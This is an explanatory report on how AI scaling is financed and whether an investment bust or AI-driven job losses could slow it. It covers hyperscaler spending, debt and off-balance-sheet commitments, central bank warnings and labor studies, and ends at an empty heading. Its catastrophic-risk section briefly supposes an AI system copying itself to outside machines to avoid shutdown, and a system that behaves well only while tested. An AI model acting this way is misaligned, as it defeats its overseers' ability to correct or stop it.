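# Could Economic Shocks or Labor Backlash Slow AI Scaling, and How Would That Change Catastrophic Risk?

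## How AI scaling is financed and where it can be slowed

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computing power, or compute, to train, test and run them. Compute comes from specialized chips in data centers, the largest of which now need as much electricity as a city. Companies and investors pay for the chips, data centers and electricity because they expect to earn the money back.

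AI scaling depends on money and building sites, so it is exposed to events that AI safety doesn't usually study. Rapid job losses could turn voters against the industry. A collapse in AI investment could leave half-built data centers without funds, and a wider financial crisis could cut off funding even for sound projects. Each of these harms might slow AI or lead governments to restrict it, though none kills anyone directly. The questions are whether such harms can slow AI and whether a slowdown would make a catastrophe less likely.

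### How money becomes compute

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. They pay largely with earnings from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software, but they also borrow. An autumn 2026 report by 董 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, put hyperscalers' bond sales for the year at almost $160 billion.

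OpenAI has no older business to fund it. It sells shares to investors who accept losses now in exchange for possible profits later, so its budget depends directly on what those investors expect. Borrowers also depend on expectations, because lenders charge more when repayment looks doubtful. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to sell $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and pay 7.875% interest. 董 explains that a project that must return 12% stops being worthwhile once the cost of borrowing gets close to 12%.

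The money then buys chips, power and sites. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet told investors about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centers. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Much of what a company spends on a new site this quarter therefore becomes usable compute only next year or later.

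With more compute, developers can train larger models and let finished models work longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that both still improve performance, though it is harder to determine by how much. Better models attract customers, whose payments support the next round of spending.

This loop has recently run in both directions at OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, helped by new models, price cuts and a push into AI agents. Then customers received its next model, GPT-6.2, poorly, and growth stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that slower growth may be one reason OpenAI is struggling to complete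 a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the target and its asking valuation. The doubts spread to the industry's suppliers, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents AI data centers to other companies, fell 12% on the day the news came out.

### The size of the spending

Capital spending is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The four largest spenders plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

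| Company | 2025, actual ($ billion) | 2026, planned ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416.4 | 720–740 |

The plans come from Fitzgerald, who collected them at the end of October. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same amounts for Amazon and Microsoft, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, gives the same range for Meta. The 2025 column comes from an earlier installment of the same tally, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, gives a similar total for that year, about $410 billion, but Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation of only $359 billion. Differences in accounting may well explain the gap. The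 research group Epoch AI notes that Microsoft counts certain new leases as capital spending, while Alphabet reports only cash payments. Not all of the spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes its retail operations, and none of the companies publishes the exact share that goes to AI.

On the $410 billion figure, the plans amount to a rise of 76 to 80% in one year. That roughly continues the earlier trend, since Epoch AI measured growth of 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 for these four companies plus Oracle. What has changed is how much room the companies have left. Free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and capital spending, came to $209 billion for the four in the year to September 2025. A year later Fitzgerald found it had fallen to $62 billion, and for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. Companies in that position must draw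 down savings, borrow or sell shares if they want to spend more, which gives lenders and shareholders a say they did not have when profits covered everything. (Promised payments that do not yet count as debt add to the strain.)

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company stock, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss reported in Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

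OpenAI's latest reported annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal expectations. An annualized figure extrapolates revenue from a recent period to a full year. Sales were still climbing during the third quarter, which is presumably why the figure exceeds four times that quarter's $10 billion, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates it. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were cash, it would last just under three years at this year's rate. OpenAI therefore has enough money for now, but it can't keep expanding for long without new investors.

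Not every AI company's finances look like OpenAI's. For the same quarter, Anthropic reported $16.96 billion of revenue and an operating loss of only $567 million, though Dina warns that the two companies count sales through partners differently.

### Where a nonlethal harm could act

A financial shock could slow AI scaling by making capital scarce. The shock need not begin with AI, since higher interest rates on government debt also make data centers harder to finance. Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). But two monthly figures are weak evidence of a trend, and June may have been unusually busy. 董 found that lenders were demanding better terms and some banks were growing more selective, but found no major deal that anyone had been forced to withdraw. At that stage, financing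 had become more expensive but was still available.

Governments can also refuse permission to build data centers. Anger over lost jobs, electricity bills, noise or water use could lead them to do so. By July 2026, more than 500 local bans on data centers were in place in the United States, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026). Some state legislators have proposed statewide moratoria, which would temporarily stop data centers from being approved or built. The number of bans is a better measure of hostility than of lost compute, because a developer blocked by one town can try the next county.

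The third way to slow AI scaling is to reduce AI companies' revenue. If a government barred employers from using AI to screen job applicants, or required them to keep human staff for certain work, AI companies would lose sales, and investors would have less reason to fund new data centers. Clear cases of this are hard to find so far. The nearest is Meta's agreement to pay US states over the harm its social media products did to teenagers. The charge cut Meta's third-quarter operating income to $13 billion, from what Gerut reports would have been $22.9 billion. Meta could have spent the difference on AI. But in the same announcement, it raised the low end of its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, and its shares went up.

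### Lower spending, slower growth, a building halt and a halt in progress

A slowdown can produce lower spending, slower growth in compute, a halt in new construction, or a halt in AI progress. One can happen without the others, but news reports often treat them as the same.

Spending is a flow, so much money per year. Compute is a stock, the total that exists at a given moment. The stock changes by a simple rule:

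compute next year = compute this year + (spending ÷ price per unit) − units retired

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the world starts with 100 units of compute, each unit costs $10 billion, and 10 units wear out or become obsolete each year. Suppose also that spending then collapses.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Units added | Units retired | Compute at year's end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
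| 1 | 700 | 70 | 10 | 160 | 60% |
| 2 | 350 | 35 | 10 | 185 | 16% |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 195 | 5% |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 195 | 0% |

Compute never shrinks, even though spending falls by six sevenths. In year 2, when investors would be talking of a crash, the world's compute still grows by a sixth. Cheaper chips would further offset the spending cut. If the price per unit also halved in year 2, the same $350 billion would buy 70 units and compute would reach 220.

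The example somewhat overstates the stock in later years because it leaves out retirements. Alphabet estimates the useful life of its servers at about six years, so the 70 units from year 1 would all need replacing at roughly the same time. A slump that lasted until then would start to reduce the stock, but a short one would not. For now, retirements are probably small compared with purchases, because the equipment now reaching the end of its life was bought when the hyperscalers spent far less.

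A company can cut its planned spending without retreating from AI. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data center capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

If new construction halted, builders would normally finish the sites they had begun, unless the halt covered those too, and owners could put newer chips into existing buildings as far as the power supply allowed. Construction can also continue while many projects are in trouble. The Financial Times reported that at least 47 large US data center projects had run into trouble in 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, but that count combines projects that were late, withdrawn by developers or denied approval. Only some of that capacity is permanently lost. In the Axios article, Sightline had found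 up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 with no sign of construction, but only nine canceled projects. It still expected the year's additions to beat the record of nearly 6 gigawatts set in 2025.

AI progress could continue even if the stock of compute stopped growing. Developers would still have their existing chips, and they keep finding ways to improve models after initial training. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or level off, for instance because of a shortage of energy or data. They think it equally possible that progress will speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. A fall in investment makes a slowdown more likely but doesn't rule out this acceleration.

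### Four sources of catastrophic risk

A catastrophe here means a disaster that kills millions of people or leaves humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least four ways, and a slowdown might not affect them all in the same way.

Misalignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a system that manages a company's computers could copy itself to outside machines so that nobody can switch it off, then work to keep people from regaining control.

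Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause great harm. For example, a small group might use an AI model to help make and spread a deadly virus. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies released several models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

AI can cause accidents without hostile intent from people or machines. For example, an electricity company might hand control of its grid to an AI system after too little testing. If the system then misread a rare fault, a whole region could lose power for weeks in winter.

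Structural risk arises from how AI changes competition, power and institutions, with no single system or user at fault. For example, two rival states might let AI make military decisions faster and faster because each fears being slower than the other. A border incident could then become a war before any leader has time to stop it, even though every system worked as designed.

Bengio and colleagues instead sort the dangers into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which correspond roughly to accidents and misalignment. The difference between these two matters in a slowdown, because more testing might prevent the grid failure but do little against a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. Systemic risks include effects on the labor market, so mass job loss could both slow AI development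 and weaken the institutions that have to manage AI.

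## Financial records: could AI investment collapse?

AI investment would collapse if its funders became unwilling or unable to keep paying. Many new sites now depend on loans, with payments due on fixed dates even if AI earns less than the borrower hoped.

### The move from profits to debt

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research center for the world's central banks, predicted this change in its January 2026 bulletin *Financing the AI boom*. The BIS expected planned investment to outgrow companies' operating cash flow and force them to borrow. A rapidly growing part of the money would come from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and similar firms outside the banks and the public bond market.

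Debt issuance tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to US Federal Reserve (Fed) figures reported in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). This borrowing rose from less than 6% of new investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe) from nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Fed puts the public debt still outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion and says private credit deals make the full total hard to measure. Before 2026, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the same Fed report.

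Bad news does more harm to a company that has borrowed to build data centers. A company that has paid for half a data center out of profits can abandon it and lose only what it has spent, but one that borrowed still owes interest on a building that earns nothing. Lenders can also take their money back by refusing to renew a loan when it comes due, whereas disappointed shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else.

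### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a $27 billion data center in Louisiana for Meta's AI. A joint venture, rather than Meta itself, borrowed the money to build it. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owns 80% of the venture through its funds, and Meta owns the other 20%. The venture sold bonds, and the largest buyer was the asset manager PIMCO. The bonds were rated A+, comfortably investment grade, and yielded 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On $27 billion, that would come to almost $1.8 billion of interest a year.

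Under terms announced in October 2025, Meta will rent the whole Louisiana campus for an initial four years, with options to stay longer. Four years of rent probably wouldn't repay the bonds, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to a limit. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a briefing from a forecasting company, puts the guarantee at $28 billion, slightly more than the project costs. The bondholders are therefore relying more on Meta's ability to pay than on the campus's resale value.

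The bonds don't appear on Meta's balance sheet because they are the joint venture's debt and, for accounting purposes, Meta doesn't control the venture. Under US rules, a tenant records a lease only when the building comes into use, so Meta will have to record the Hyperion lease once the site opens, but normally only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. The guarantee adds to Meta's recorded debt only if Meta will probably have to pay it. Companies describe such commitments in their filings, but an investor who looks only at the debt line will miss them.

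### Why the two central banks' totals differ

Many companies have made promises like Meta's, and in November 2026 two central banks added them up. These promises are off-balance-sheet commitments, which are future payments that accounting rules do not record as debt. The European Central Bank (ECB) found more than $4 trillion of them at eight companies, as of the second quarter. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The ECB counted the same seven plus Anthropic.

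Anthropic probably explains some of the difference, because an AI lab promises large future payments for computing power. The two central banks also used different methods, and both reported their totals only as "more than" a round number, so the real gap may not be $1 trillion. Including a lab may also count some computing power twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to lease a building to supply it, the total includes both promises.

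The Fed's total consists of more than $1 trillion in leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays an agreed minimum even if it no longer wants the goods. Both kinds of commitment are growing fast. The rating agency Moody's, which Shaping Tomorrow cites, counted $662 billion in leases not yet begun at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The Fed's total covers a larger group of companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) also reports that the commitments have grown faster than recorded debt.

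The $3 trillion total overstates the companies' hidden debt, partly because the Fed added up future payments without discounting them. A dollar due in 15 years costs less than a dollar due today, so a promise to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion in the total but is worth only about $9.7 billion now at an interest rate of 6%. The total also includes guarantees, which may never cost anything, and leases, which give the companies the use of buildings in return. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the figure a "potential maximum nominal value" in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). Even after a generous discount, the promises are probably larger than the seven companies' ordinary debt, which Barr expected to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*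 (2026) reports that the debt had already passed that level by midyear.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who then buys the supplier's products. The ECB objects that such deals inflate expected revenue, because the supplier's own financing creates part of the demand.

Suppose an AI lab earns $2 billion a year from its users and spends everything it has on chips. In year 1 a chipmaker also invests $10 billion in the lab in exchange for shares, but in year 2 it invests nothing.

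| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's investment in the lab | 10 | 0 |
| Lab's income from its own users | 2 | 2 |
| Chipmaker's sales to the lab | 12 | 2 |

The chipmaker's sales fall by five sixths, even though the lab's users pay the same amount as before. The chipmaker's reported profit in Year 1 also made its finances look better than they were. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it reported a profit of $8 billion while its cash fell by $2 billion. Its shares in the lab may be worth far more than $10 billion if the lab thrives, but if the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the customer.

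Rising share values can make the investors look more profitable, too. Lichtenberg notes that "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon includes gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is also a customer of both. Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave. Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans, according to 樊. In a slump, a chipmaker would have to pay out on those guarantees just as its sales were falling.

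In the foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". It does not prove that the demand is fake. Users paid OpenAI and Anthropic about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That annual figure is about 15% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year. The comparison is rough, since those companies have other AI customers and their data centers should earn money for years, but it suggests how much future growth they are assuming.

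### What the central banks modeled and what they only warned of

In the May 2026 edition of its *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB simulated a financial shock that began in private credit and spread to shares, risky company loans and high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is less likely to repay. Direct losses at eurozone financial institutions were limited, but the wider fall in prices did more damage, particularly to insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. This is the nearest thing to a test of an AI bust, but the shock was to private credit as a whole, and the simulation measured losses in Europe, while most of the companies building AI infrastructure are American.

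*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), a box in the ECB's November review, lists features that the AI boom shares with the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They include debt-like commitments outside companies' accounts, loans that outlast the equipment they paid for, and credit ratings that bond investors may not trust. The evidence on the ratings is modest. The extra interest that investors demand on hyperscalers' bonds has begun to rise relative to that on other companies' bonds.

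Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had started to model AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment. The Fed's published evidence so far is its count of commitments and a survey. In September and October it asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and advisory firms what threatened the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Minutes of the Fed's interest-rate committee also mentioned the risk, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

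The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* estimated how much a 10% oil supply shock would add to inflation after a year. The effect depended on conditions before the shock, such as how tight the labor market was. Such a shock matters to AI only indirectly, through interest rates. The BIS's January bulletin had judged the AI boom's risks to financial stability to be moderate, as long as AI companies met high earnings expectations.

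The Bank of England has mostly issued warnings. In December 2025 it cited industry forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could top $5 trillion over five years, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The forecasts had about half of that money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In June 2026 the Bank's financial policy committee again pointed to high prices for risky assets and weaknesses in private credit, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

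We can't predict the date of a crash from this evidence. The Bank of England was already worried in December 2025, and the four largest spenders then planned to increase their investment by more than three quarters. When almost everyone in a survey names the same danger, it may be close, or the respondents may only have read the same news. The totals are more useful for judging how far losses would spread in a bust.

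### How a bust would unfold

A bust could start with disappointing revenue. The ECB thinks current share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, so AI companies could keep growing and still fall short of them. In a small example, CoreWeave's shares fell after OpenAI's sales stalled.

Lenders would then ask for wider credit spreads, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe government bond. Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion data center, borrows $8 billion and expects to earn $700 million a year after running costs. At 6.5%, the interest is $520 million a year and the project makes money. If the rate rises to 9%, the interest is $720 million, so the project loses money even before the developer repays any of the loan. Existing fixed-rate loans would not change until they came due, so higher rates would first hurt projects that had not yet borrowed and companies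 that had to refinance.

Developers in that position would cancel orders for chips and equipment. Circular financing would make the cancellations worse, because a chipmaker with falling sales has less money to invest in its customers. Some hyperscalers' leases would also fall through, even if the hyperscalers were willing to pay, because the developers couldn't finish the buildings.

Falling chip prices would come next. Shaping Tomorrow gives AI hardware a life of four to six years, so chips are poor security for a loan even in good times. Suppose a cloud company borrows $7 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, repays $2 billion and then goes bankrupt, still owing $5 billion. If other failed companies are selling the same chips and the company's chips are now worth only $3 billion, the lender loses $2 billion. If the chipmaker had guaranteed a value of $5 billion, it would bear that loss instead.

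The losses would then reach private lenders and insurers. According to the Fed, the riskier parts of data center debt belong largely to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders. These lenders include business development companies, investment companies that lend mainly to small and midsize businesses. Some were under strain before any AI bust. 樊 reports that business development companies' prices had recently fallen, funds were limiting withdrawals and more money was leaving than arriving. A fund in that state can't easily lend more, even to a sound project.

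A collapse in AI investment would also affect banks. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds, utilities and other parts of the business. Most of these borrowers could keep paying in a slump, so that figure is not a forecast of losses. Barr worried that investors can't see which lenders hold the risk, so they may sell everything that might be affected when confidence falls. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* points out that the buildout has also drawn in a broad range of industries. Forced selling could therefore hit companies that have little to do with AI.

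The hyperscalers' own commitments would affect them more slowly. The ECB expects that, if earnings disappoint, the full debt behind the buildout would gradually move onto their balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to prevent downgrades and fire sales. Meta would not face a similarly sudden change with Hyperion, because it would record the lease when the building opened and pay on the guarantee only if it left.

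The sequence can stop at any step. In the autumn of 2026, lenders asked for higher interest, but the major deals still went through. A bust also requires the later steps, in particular so many canceled orders and failed borrowers that one lender's losses make the others stop lending.

### Reasons to expect a smaller fall

If AI sales disappointed, the hyperscalers' older businesses would still bring in cash, and a hyperscaler could stop its free cash flow from shrinking by building less. A default by one of them therefore looks unlikely. But being able to cut investment protects lenders more than it protects AI scaling.

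Some of the demand is clearly real. Microsoft reported in October that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, and Anthropic is close to covering its operating costs. If one lab loses revenue because customers move to a competitor, the industry still needs just as many chips. Demand would fall across the industry only if businesses decided that AI isn't worth its price or that cheaper models are good enough.

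Binding contracts would slow a fall in AI investment. Once a company has committed to years of payments for chips and buildings, canceling saves it little, so it may as well use them. But the contracts hold only if the customer can pay. Microsoft will almost certainly pay what it owes under a take-or-pay contract, but a lab that needs new investors every year depends on finding them to make its payments.

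The lenders may also be more patient than those of 2008. Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds suit data centers better than bank deposits do, because depositors can withdraw their money overnight and pension funds do not need theirs for decades. As chief economist at Apollo, a large private credit firm, Slok has a financial interest in this conclusion. His argument works well for buildings and power connections with a useful life of 20 years, but less well for the chips inside. Some funds have also already limited withdrawals, which suggests that not every private lender has patient investors.

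In September 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that AI labs carry so much legal liability that they can only "go to the government and say, nationalise us, please". Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, extends the argument to the debt behind the data centers and predicts that the US government will end up bearing the risk. The title refers to the mortgage company that the government took over in 2008. This is one blogger's prediction, but it is worth taking seriously because the government treats AI as a matter of national security and widespread losses at life insurers would reach ordinary savers.

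A government rescue would not necessarily keep AI scaling going. The government saved Fannie Mae, but homebuilding kept falling into 2009 because rescuing lenders does not create buyers. To keep data center construction going, the government would have to buy computing power, take shares in the labs or guarantee new loans, and voters who already dislike data centers might object. The expectation of a rescue could also make the eventual bust larger, because lenders have less reason to be careful now if they think the government will cover their losses.

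Central banks might be less able to help than usual. They often cut interest rates in a financial slump, but in late 2026 high energy prices were pushing up inflation and the major central banks were raising rates. Some US policymakers had floated an increase of half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking. If AI stocks crashed while inflation was still high, the Fed would have to choose between rescuing markets and controlling prices.

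### Who would cut first

Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave would probably be the first to cut new construction. They have no advertising or retail business to fall back on, they borrow heavily against their chips, and a few customers provide much of their income. But their existing data centers would mostly keep running, even through a bankruptcy. A new owner who bought the chips cheaply would use them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and staff.

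AI labs differ more from one another. OpenAI has enough reserves to keep going through a bad quarter, but it could still cut its plans for later years. That would immediately hurt its suppliers, which borrow against its promises to buy from them. Anthropic needs less outside money to keep operating but would struggle to keep growing as fast without it. Smaller labs without large reserves or sales would be in trouble first.

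The hyperscalers would be the last to cut spending, but their cuts would matter most. If the four largest reduced their planned spending by a tenth, about $73 billion a year would disappear, well over the cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. A modest reduction in Amazon's or Microsoft's plans would therefore be a stronger sign of a slowdown in AI scaling than the bankruptcy of a cloud company.

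A lab short of money would have to choose between training new models and serving its users. It would probably limit free use, which takes up computing power without bringing in payment, and drop side projects before it gave up its next major model. Serving paying users brings in money now, while training costs money now and may bring some in next year. But customers can switch to a better model within days, so a lab that stopped training to save money might soon have fewer users to serve.

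A fall in demand could increase training for a while. Labs can use many of the same chips to train models and to serve users, and a lab with a take-or-pay contract has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. If users sent fewer requests, the lab could train on the idle chips at little extra cost until the contract ran out. A credit shock would instead stop the lab from adding chips while its users still needed the ones it had, so the lab would have to divide a fixed supply between training and paying customers.

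## Labor statistics: how fast is AI displacing workers?

AI could cause an economic shock by earning too little, which would set off an investment bust, or by doing people's work well enough to displace them. Displacement means that people lose jobs, or are not hired, because AI does the work. Economists agree that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they disagree about whether displacement has begun.

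### Why displacement is hard to measure

Layoffs lead to benefit claims and sometimes news stories, but an employer's decision not to fill a job leaves no such record. The graduate who would have been hired may work in a café and count as employed, or stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The two figures come from different surveys, so one month's mismatch means little, but low unemployment doesn't prove that employers are hiring.

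In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the policy group RAISE US estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the estimate was 33.4 million, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

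The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that core white-collar sectors added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. If they had kept up that pace from April 2023, they would now have about 2.7 million more jobs than they do, assuming both reports cover roughly the same jobs. But if companies overhired during the pandemic, the 2023 peak was unsustainable and part of the later fall is a correction.

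Interest rates are another possible cause. They began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding. Tariffs can have a similar effect by raising costs. The Burning Glass researchers say that interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of the gap. To separate AI's effect from these other causes, economists need to compare workers who face the same economy but differ in how much of their work AI can do.

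### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, made that comparison with records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Then, separately for each age group, they compared employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations with employment in the other three.

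Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

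The gap exists because employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers who already have these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use Anthropic's model Claude. In some occupations users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude (automation), while in others they mostly work on tasks with its help (augmentation). Young people's employment fell in occupations with more automation, by about 10% for each additional standard deviation. Occupations with more augmentation show no such decline. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimated decline almost unchanged. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference.

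Pandemic over-hiring also explains the decline poorly. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by November 2022 it had returned to about its earlier level. It has since fallen about 17 points further.

When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks from 18% to 9%. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, because something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson's team points out that AI itself could be hurting graduates in particular, since language models are good at what colleges teach.

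The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is statistically compatible with zero. The paper describes its findings as early indicators and does not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

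### Evidence from Denmark and national surveys

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, employers that use AI should cut back more than those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes over the same period among those that hadn't.

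They found almost no difference. The results rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the fall.

This conflicts with the view that AI explains the American decline. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because the Danish records stop in December 2024, when AI systems could do far less on their own. But it can't explain all of it, because the ADP gap was already large by then. Comparing firms with and without AI could also miss some of the effect if firms without it hired less because they expected to adopt it soon or lost customers to firms that had it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues raise this objection to adoption studies generally, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the Danish result.

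The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole US labor market, because large-scale automation should reduce the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. The lab's first report found a broadly stable labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 14, 2026 update again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

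Yale's result is compatible with the payroll study. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the total.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group most likely to suffer. Using the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, they found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They also found no significant rise when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. A graduate who settles for a worse job doesn't count as unemployed, which may reconcile this finding with the payroll data. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the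 labor market* points out, so it could miss a modest effect on a narrow group.

Employers have probably become less willing to hire young people for work that AI can do, and AI is probably one of the reasons. The 19% figure is too high as an estimate of AI's nationwide effect, because the gap is much smaller in the national survey. None of these sources shows AI reducing employment across the whole economy.

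### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

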